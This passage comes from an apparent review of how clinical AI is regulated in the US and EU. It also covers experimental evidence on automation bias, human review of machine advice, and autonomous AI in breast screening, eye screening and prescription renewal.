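The January guidance offers little help with software that holds a conversation or carries out several tasks by itself. In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on programs that generate text or other content. It is neither draft guidance nor a proposal to change policy. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, health-care providers and device firms sent in hundreds of comments.

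The paper would rate a function on one scale for the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, and on another for what the software does. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* lists the four levels of the second scale: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, taking an action under a health professional's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* gives prescribing a drug as an example of full autonomy. The agency is also considering whether to evaluate such software similarly to how hospitals assess and credential physicians.

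These scales would account for differences in how directive advice is, which the 2016 criteria mostly miss. The FDA asks, for example, whether telling patients to talk to their doctor really makes a program less directive. It also recognises that a conversation may begin with general information and drift into telling the patient what to do.

The proposal is far from a usable rule. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the proposal does not settle which programs are devices or how much evidence each level of risk would require. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for close monitoring afterwards, which would rely more on hospitals' ability to notice errors. After the FDA's first discussion paper on AI in 2019, key guidance took years to arrive,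 so hospitals may have to set their own limits for some time.

### Oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on both the makers and the users of high-risk AI. Medical software is high-risk if an outside body must certify it as a device, which is the case for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The Act separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk.

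Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. How much oversight is necessary depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

The article does not require a person to approve every output. Lawmakers required something similar for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, where two people must usually verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. They wrote no such rule for medicine. A program that reports normal X-rays on its own could therefore comply if people at the hospital understood how it fails and could override it or switch it off.

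Article 26 covers the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation that uses the system. A hospital would have to follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Where the hospital controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. A hospital that allowed radiologists to reject machine reports but gave them only a few seconds for each film would struggle to show that it had provided the necessary support.

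These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Medical devices fall under the later date. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties would not apply directly, so hospitals can't be certain that Articles 14 and 26, as now written, will ever cover their devices.

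Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU data protection law that has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. European data protection authorities count decisions about access to health services among those with similarly significant effects. A solely automated decision of this kind may still be lawful if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If it relies on health data, as almost any clinical decision does, it is lawful only with safeguards for the person and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

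Under the authorities' guidelines, a hospital could not avoid Article 22 merely by having a doctor sign each output, because token involvement doesn't count. The guidelines require oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. A hospital's risk score could arguably fall under the same rule if staff nearly always followed it. But the case was about lending, and a court might decide that a doctor who examines the patient adds enough judgement to make the situation different.

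### Decisions that American states reserve for people

Some states have narrower rules that specify who must decide. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. Only a physician or another qualified health professional may make that judgement, and they must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

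The ban applies only to decisions that go against the patient, so insurers can still use software to approve claims. This makes sense because a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment. Arizona has since adopted a related rule that, from July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to personally review denials based on medical necessity, using independent judgement and not relying solely on a recommendation from another source.

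Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, forbids companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Therapists can use AI for administrative work, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect clients' emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves the plan. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000.

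The Illinois law fits the view that a therapist's relationship with the patient is part of the treatment. But it would still apply if trials found that an AI program helped some patients as much as a therapist did, or helped people who would otherwise go untreated. Legislators may reasonably want to wait for that evidence, but the ban makes it harder to collect in Illinois.

Most doctors who treat patients face looser limits. Since September 2025, for example, Texas has allowed practitioners to use AI in diagnosis if they review the records it creates. The state lets practitioners decide how much weight to give the AI's advice.

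A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would move the line in the other direction by allowing AI to count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. The software would need permission from the state and authorisation from the FDA. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025, and it went straight to a House committee. A similar bill from 2023 never became law. Neither bill gives hospitals authority to let software prescribe. Separately, Utah has waived some of its own rules for a trial of AI prescription renewals.

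### What professional bodies ask of doctors

Professional bodies can't change device law, but they influence what licensing boards and courts expect of a doctor. In 2023 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US physicians, adopted principles that call for specified points of human intervention in decisions influenced by AI. The principles also say that physicians should apply their own judgement earlier in a patient's care when the potential harm is greater. The AMA has also called on the FDA to adopt risk-based oversight of generative AI. These are advocacy positions from an organisation whose members have a professional interest in keeping decisions with physicians. They still deserve consideration, but that interest is a reason to ask for evidence that a physician's involvement improves the result.

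The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline doctors. Its 2024 report, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, advises that a doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be ready to explain why. Following it without a rationale may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from the recommendation should document the reason.

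Asking for a rationale is stricter than asking for a signature, because doctors can't give a rationale for following or rejecting advice they haven't considered. But the demands on doctors are uneven, since only those who disagree with the advice have to write something down at the time. The federation's guidance is not binding, though an individual state board could adopt it.

### Substance or label

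A doctor's signature on a decision can be little more than a formality. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) describes a system at the health insurer that flagged mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the tests or procedures Cigna would cover for it. Company doctors then signed off the denials in batches, rejecting more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Cigna disputed this account and said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care.

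On paper, doctors had made all of these decisions, which might satisfy a law that only requires a doctor's approval. The Illinois rule on treatment plans has this weakness because it requires review without describing what a proper review involves. California's law is better because it names what the reviewer must consider, and nobody can consider a patient's history and circumstances in 1.2 seconds. Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies also depends on whether a person could and did influence the outcome, not just on whether someone signed off.

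The FDA's criterion can establish that a clinician had the information to disagree with the software, but not that anyone used it. Having that information is a real requirement, as the mammogram program's failure shows. Whether "the clinician decides" is true in a given hospital depends on what clinicians there do, which can't be determined from the product's labelling.

Enforcing the stricter laws requires records of how reviewers work. Review times can expose an extreme case like Cigna's. Override rates mean little until someone has checked which outputs were right, because a reviewer who never disagrees may be careless or working with very accurate software.

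## Experiments on clinicians who receive machine advice

Rules that leave the final decision to a clinician rely on the clinician to notice when the software is wrong. AHRQ, the US government's health-care quality research agency, warns that people do not always review machine output effectively and consistently. Researchers can test this by giving doctors a written description of a patient, called a vignette, along with deliberately wrong advice, and comparing their answers with those of doctors who received sound advice or none. Most of the recent experiments use large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that generate text and can suggest diagnoses.

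### Deliberately wrong advice

Researchers in Pakistan ran one of the most direct tests in the summer of 2025. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, ordinary reference works, or both. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

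Graders scored the answers without knowing which advice each physician had received. Physicians with sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, and the data are compatible with a true difference of 8 to 20 points. Physicians with sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice.

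Using the advice was optional, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it. Three of the six recommendations were sound in both groups, so the average scores understate the harm in the cases where the advice was altered. If the altered recommendations caused the entire drop in scores, scores on those three vignettes fell by about 28 points.

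The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. A separate simulation with 223 health professionals did compare wrong advice with a baseline. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, wrong recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below that baseline, which means some clinicians who would have been right on their own followed the wrong advice.

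It is easy to overestimate how often automation bias occurs, because a doctor can make the same mistake as the software without being influenced by it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in which trainee doctors read breast images, counts any answer that matches the software's wrong suggestion as automation bias, so its count would include trainees who would have given the same answer anyway.

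*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis as an AI assistant, both when they could see its suggestions and when they couldn't. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with computer-simulated patients. The assistant listened to every conversation and generated possible diagnoses, but displayed them to the doctors only in a randomly selected set of consultations. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see the assistant and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't.

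More than half of the agreement with wrong advice would therefore probably have occurred without the assistant. The remaining 17 points could reflect overreliance, but a difference of that size could also be due to chance in such a small study. Overall, the assistant helped. Doctors listed up to three diagnoses per patient, and the right one was on the list in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. But the cases were deliberately hard, the doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, and at least one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

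### When the advice is mostly right

Doctors generally answer more accurately with a language model when nobody has tampered with it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a program that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages behind its answers. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and sources and could change their own. They got 70.8% right alone and 82.6% after seeing CORA's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

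Some of that improvement may have come from thinking about the question a second time, or from having any reference text at all, since no group did either without CORA. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, provides better evidence of a benefit. The trial tested a customised version of GPT-4 with 70 US physicians. The program set out where its diagnoses agreed and disagreed with theirs. Physicians who used only conventional resources, such as medical websites, scored 75%. Those who consulted the program after giving their own answers scored 82%, and those who consulted it first scored 85%.

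The program scored 87% by itself, not significantly different from either assisted group's score. An earlier trial found a much wider gap. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model helps doctors diagnose better than conventional resources do. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among 50 physicians, those with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also reports that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

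The doctors in that 2024 trial had access to a very good AI system and barely benefited. They may not have known how to question it, and Everett and colleagues built their version of the system partly to solve that problem. They used the same vignettes and scoring as the earlier trial and credit their better results to the new design. That is plausible, but their participants were also more used to the technology. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

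Results also depend on what physicians have to decide. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a later randomised trial of patient-management decisions, in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. Here too, the physicians with GPT-4 did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

### How review can add errors

A reviewer can make machine output worse even while catching many of its errors. Suppose software handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers check every case and correct 40 of the errors, so 60 remain. They also overturn 5% of the 900 correct outputs, which adds 45 errors. The total is then 105 errors, five more than without review.

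The reviewers in this example don't seem careless. They catch two errors in every five and leave 95% of the correct outputs alone. But correct outputs are nine times as common as wrong ones, so even a low rate of mistaken overrides does a lot of damage. If *m* is the software's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *w* the share of its correct outputs that they overturn, review reduces the number of errors only when:

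*c* × *m* > *w* × (1 − *m*)

With an error rate of 10%, reviewers who overturn 5% of correct outputs have to catch more than 45% of the errors to do any good. The same reviewers could be useful with a weaker program and harmful with a better one:

| Software errors in 1,000 cases | Errors corrected (40%) | Correct outputs overturned (5%) | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 40 | 160 |
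| 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| 20 | 8 | 49 | 61 |

The two rates would probably change with the software, because reviewers who learn that a program is very accurate may override it less. The seriousness of the errors also matters, since most people would accept 45 unnecessary scans to catch 40 missed tumours. But if all the errors were equally harmful, review would fail the test described earlier.

The results from Chanda and colleagues follow the same pattern. In 219 of the 736 decisions, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of these and the physician in 48. The physicians switched to CORA's correct answer 110 times, rejected it 61 times, and kept their own correct answer over CORA's wrong one 31 times. They were therefore right in 141 of the 219 decisions, but would have been right in 171 if they had accepted every answer from CORA.

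In each of those 61 rejections, the physician trusted the machine too little, so automation bias can't explain them. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this opposite tendency algorithmic aversion. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) studied it in an experiment with professional radiologists, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses across the board, because the radiologists gave them too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own observations, although both came partly from the same image.

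A group of doctors, or even a single doctor, can thus both underuse and overuse the software's advice. A hospital that tells its staff to trust the software less may reduce overuse but increase underuse.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, many of them outside medicine. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The combination tended to beat both when the people were more accurate than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. These averages cover very different tasks and should not settle whether to combine the two for any particular task, but they undermine the common assumption that a person and a machine together must be safer than either alone.

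### Experience and explanations

Two experiments are relevant to whether senior staff are better at resisting bad advice, as hospitals might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without software that sometimes marked harmless features.

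| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Same scans, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The most experienced readers did best in both studies, but in the mammogram study even they were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Their steady performance in the aneurysm study is based on only 30 readings. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the mammogram figures directly to practice because the "AI" was simulated. Almost a third of its later suggestions were wrong, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep using a real program that unreliable.

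If experience isn't enough to protect clinicians from bad advice, the software could show its reasons. The FDA's exemption for decision support relies on a similar idea. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians who receive advice from a program with a systematic bias, such as diagnosing pneumonia too readily in patients over a certain age. The biased advice reduced clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with working unaided. When clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the program, their accuracy was still 9.1 points below the unaided level. The small improvement could have been due to chance.

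Explanations often add little even when the software is useful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the software's prediction. Adding a map of the image areas behind the prediction raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

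Maps of this kind show which parts of an image a program used but not why it reached its conclusion. A language model can give reasons in words, and Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether the format matters in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly divided 101 US radiologists into four groups, each of which diagnosed the same 20 published cases with CT or MRI images. One group worked unaided. The other three each saw a different format of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

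The step-by-step format improved accuracy by 12.2 points over working unaided. The gains from the other two formats, 5.0 and 2.5 points, could have been due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors, but their figures on wrong diagnoses don't support this well. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and the diagnosis alone 30.6% of the time.

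Part of the benefit may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. In cases where its output was right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step version had no significant advantage. The radiologists with the ranked list had the most trouble and adopted a wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases, even though doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early.

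Citations can have a similar effect. When CORA was wrong and a physician had started with the right answer, the physician kept that answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the cited passages seemed to support CORA's. If at least one did, the physician kept it in only 8 of 23. Chanda and colleagues suspect that physicians often took a passage about the right disease or drug as support for CORA's answer, even though it didn't establish that the answer was correct.

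These numbers are small, and causation could run the other way. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have been more inclined to think the passages supported it. To settle this, an experiment would need to assign good and bad citations at random. Until then, hospitals should not assume that a product that cites sources will make doctors check more carefully.

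### Remedies that researchers have tested

Clinicians who see a machine's output first may anchor on it, meaning they stay too close to the first answer they see. One proposed remedy is to have them commit to a judgement before seeing the output. Everett and colleagues tested both orders and found no significant difference in overall scores, though their trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about ten points. Physicians who saw the machine's output first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the task that would most directly affect a patient.

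The trial does not show that doctors are safer when they see the machine's answer first. It did not plant errors, and a fairly accurate program will do some good just by steering doctors towards its answers. When doctors went first, they also pasted their answers into the program along with the vignette, which may have made the program less useful as a check on them. In a sample of cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the program's list 48% of the time when the doctor went first, but only 3% of the time when the program did. The program did not always follow its instructions to ignore the doctor's input.

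*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 versions of eight language models on 61 published case records. When given a clinician's expert reasoning, all 21 included the correct final diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 points, partly because they repeated what the clinician had written. Misleading reasoning made 14 of them significantly worse. A model therefore can't provide an independent second opinion once it has been given the clinician's opinion.

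A hospital could avoid both kinds of anchoring by having the program and the clinician work separately and showing each the other's answer only at the end. This would take the clinician more time than approving a draft, but it would also leave a record of when the clinician changed their mind and whether the change was an improvement. Everett's trial did not test quite this arrangement. Among the clinicians who answered before seeing the program's output, seeing it raised the score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

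Showing uncertainty has better experimental support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 72 AI-trained physicians into two groups. Both could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six vignettes, three of which contained deliberate errors in the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a green, amber or red signal and a numerical rating averaged from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, though the data are compatible with a benefit from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

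The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the signal for each case. It may also overstate how well the method works, because the researchers inserted the errors, and other language models can probably spot an inserted error more easily than one they would have made themselves. If all the models are prone to the same error, the signal might turn green beside a wrong answer, and physicians might then trust that answer more than if they had seen no signal. A hospital would need to test the signal on errors its own software had made.

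The benefit of training is harder to assess. All of the physicians in both of Qazi's trials had training in AI, and flawed advice still misled many of those in the first trial, so twenty hours of instruction does not guarantee resistance. But without an untrained comparison group, the trials cannot show whether training made physicians somewhat more resistant. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* cannot measure the effect of training either, since all 60 of its participants were trained. A useful trial would randomly assign the training and measure how often doctors reject wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice, because a course that only made them more suspicious might do as much harm as good.

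The most radical remedy is to give each case to either a human or a machine, rather than have one check the other. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists' mistakes in using AI can be corrected, it would be best to send some cases to radiologists and others to the software, and seldom to have radiologists work with AI assistance. According to Medical Economics, an essay in *JAMA* similarly argues that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it also outperforms humans who use AI.

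Dividing cases between clinicians and the machine requires a way to tell beforehand which ones suit the machine. Everett and colleagues cite earlier work on detecting breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, in which a program learned to be most accurate where pathologists were weakest and to pass cases to them when their judgement was likely to be more useful. Such an algorithm can also assign a case wrongly, and then the patient has no second reader. Dividing the cases could still be safer than a weak human check, but a hospital would have to compare the two arrangements on its own cases and count the most harmful errors separately.

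### From vignettes to wards

A vignette presents the doctor with facts that someone else has already collected. On a ward, the doctor has to decide what to ask, what to examine and which tests to order, and wrong advice could affect any of these choices before the doctor considers a diagnosis. Vignettes may also overstate how well language models perform, because the models' training text often includes similar cases. These experiments can't establish how much a program would help with a patient who gives a confused history or whose record is missing an important result.

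The planted errors are also far more frequent than a hospital should tolerate. If wrong advice lowers a doctor's score by 28 points, the rough estimate from the first Pakistani trial, the average loss is 14 points when half of the recommendations are wrong. If only one in 20 were wrong, it would be 1.4 points, and the benefit of the other 19 might easily outweigh that. But doctors who have seen hundreds of correct recommendations in a row may stop checking, an effect that an hour-long experiment can't measure, and each rare error could then be more dangerous than it was in the trial.

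Real wards have safeguards that vignettes leave out. A doctor can examine the patient again, ask a colleague or order another test, and a nurse may notice that the treatment isn't working. But doctors on wards are also tired and interrupted, and unlike most volunteers in these studies, they may have no interest in AI. Nobody knows whether doctors on wards catch more errors than doctors given six vignettes and 75 minutes at a computer. AMIA argues that having a clinician check the output isn't enough, because the clinician has so little information in a single encounter, and wants the organisation to supervise the software continuously.

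Some evidence from real care suggests that doctors do not simply copy what a language model gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A statistical test could hardly distinguish the two sets of notes, and they did not differ significantly in the diagnoses, the tests ordered or the treatment plans. However, the comparison does not show whether doctors caught the chatbot's individual mistakes.

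Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) that studies focused on accuracy and reliance often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians. Software that confirms a diagnosis the doctor already knows adds nothing, however often the two agree. A prompt to ask about a symptom the doctor had not considered might help a great deal, but a test that scores only the final answer could miss this.

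A hospital can measure its own reviewers without waiting for better trials. It could mix past cases with known outcomes into the normal workload, some with correct software output and some with errors the software actually made. It could then count how often reviewers catch the errors and how often they overturn correct output. The test cases must not affect any patient's care, and staff should know that such tests take place, but not which cases are tests. With these two rates and the software's error rate, the hospital could work out whether its review prevents more errors than it adds.

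## Trials and live services in which the machine decides some cases

If human review adds more errors than it removes, or costs more than it is worth, a hospital could let software decide some cases alone. A few services in breast screening, eye screening and prescribing already do this or nearly do. The best screening studies compared the software's decisions with cancers that appeared later or with the findings of independent experts. Utah's prescription service has mostly reported how often doctors agreed with its software, which is much weaker evidence of safety.

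### Breast screening

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial let a program called Transpara decide whether the second reading was necessary. The program scored each woman's images from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the program marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

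Radiologists always decided whether to recall a woman for more tests. But the software had some influence over this decision too, because the trial's plan instructed radiologists to recall women with risk scores in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found at screening in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancers detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*. Gommers and colleagues (2026) later reported in *The Lancet* on the interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one was due.

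| | Software sets the number of readers | Two readers for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the software group found 76 more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and false alarms were about equally common in the two groups. The most important safety result is the rate of interval cancers, which include tumours that both the software and the radiologist missed. This rate was 12% lower with the software, but the data are compatible with a rate between 35% lower and 18% higher. The investigators had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the new arrangement passed, but the trial did not establish that the arrangement prevents interval cancers.

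The 76 extra cancers are harder to interpret. Of these, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not grown beyond the duct or lobule where they began, and some cancers of this kind would never have harmed the woman. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screening, the number of interval cancers should have fallen by far more than 11. Most would probably have been found at the next screening or afterwards, or never. Finding a tumour two years early could save a woman's life if it is dangerous, but exposes her to unnecessary surgery if it is harmless. The trial has not yet shown how many of the extra cancers were dangerous and how many were harmless.

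Germany's PRAIM study tested a looser arrangement in ordinary screening. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Two radiologists still read every woman's images, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI. The software tagged images it classified as clearly normal. If a radiologist judged images normal that the software had classified as highly suspicious, an alert marked the area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

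The study covered 463,094 women at 12 sites. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one reader used the AI viewer and 5.7 when neither did, and they recalled a similar share of women in both groups. The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses among the 260,739 women in the AI group. Radiologists chose when to use the viewer, so the groups were not randomized and may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments did not fully correct.

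PRAIM also gives a rough idea of how many cancers would be missed if no radiologist read the "normal" images. The software tagged more than half of all examinations as normal, and radiologists found 20 cancers among them in the AI group, about 1% of the roughly 1,750 cancers found in that group. The true loss could be larger, because a reader who sees a "normal" tag may look less carefully and the 2025 results did not include interval cancers. A programme would need interval-cancer figures before it dropped the human readers. The conclusion from MASAI that one reader was enough for most women also depended on such figures.

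### Diabetic eye screening

In some American clinics, software checks images of the retina for blood vessel damage caused by diabetes, and no clinician looks at them. The damage can eventually cause blindness, but treatment works well if it starts early. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to detect the damage without a doctor interpreting the result.

A staff member at a primary care clinic photographs both eyes, and the software checks whether the photographs are good enough. If they are, it refers patients with more than mild disease to an eye specialist and advises everyone else to return for screening in a year. The software therefore decides which patients see a specialist, who then decides on treatment.

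Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 patients in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. An independent reading centre, using better images than the software had, determined which patients had the disease. The software detected 87.2% of those who did and correctly gave a negative result to 90.7% of those who did not. It gave a result for 96% of patients.

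About 24% of the patients analysed had more than mild disease. Among 1,000 similar patients with usable images, the software would correctly refer about 209, miss 31 and refer 71 unnecessarily. The 31 missed patients would be told they could wait a year. That delay is usually tolerable, but only if they come back, because the disease tends to progress slowly and the next screening offers another chance to find it.

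Comparing the software with a specialist would also be misleading where most patients never see one. A program that misses one case in eight can still find far more disease than a specialist whom only one in five patients visits. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), Wolf, Channa and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI examination during their clinic visit or to the usual referral. Everyone offered the AI examination had one, while only 22% of the others completed an eye examination within six months. Of the patients the software referred, 64% then went to a specialist.

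Clinics can also take worse photographs than trial sites do. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes the use of a Google program for the same disease at clinics in Thailand. The program rejected 21% of the images in the first six months, partly because nurses had to take them in rooms that were too bright. Rejecting a poor image is safer than basing a result on it, but some patients whose images were rejected then faced a trip to a distant hospital even though nothing was known to be wrong with their eyes. A clinic considering autonomous screening should therefore measure the share of rejected images as well as the accuracy of the results.

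### Conversations that a doctor must approve

Language models can interview patients and also read images, so a doctor might supervise many consultations without conducting any. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. Their system, g-AMIE, is a version of a Google research program that takes a patient's medical history but is not allowed to give individual advice.

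The system questions the patient by text, then writes a summary, a likely diagnosis, a management plan and a draft message to the patient. A primary care doctor later reads all this, edits it if necessary and decides whether to send the message. The patient receives nothing that amounts to a diagnosis or treatment plan before the doctor's review.

In 60 simulated consultations with actors, evaluators compared g-AMIE with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and doctors who worked under the same restriction. The system did better than them at taking histories, summarising cases and proposing plans. Supervising doctors also made better final decisions when they worked from its notes. Supervision took less time than doctors had needed for whole consultations in an earlier study.

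The comparison is unfair to the clinicians, as the paper acknowledges. Doctors do not normally interview patients by text while withholding all advice, and they had little practice at it. The estimate of time saved comes from comparing two separate studies. Real patients, unlike actors, also have no script and may leave out the symptom that matters. The supervising doctor can correct a bad plan but cannot easily notice that the system failed to ask a question. This difficulty has also turned out to be central in Utah, where the patients are real.

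### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since December 2025, people in Utah have been able to have some prescriptions renewed by Doctronic, an AI health service, for $4 each. Normally only licensed professionals may renew prescriptions, but a 2024 state law allows Utah to waive rules for companies that test AI under supervision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how the service must work. Despite the word "Draft" in its title, the parties signed it in October 2025.

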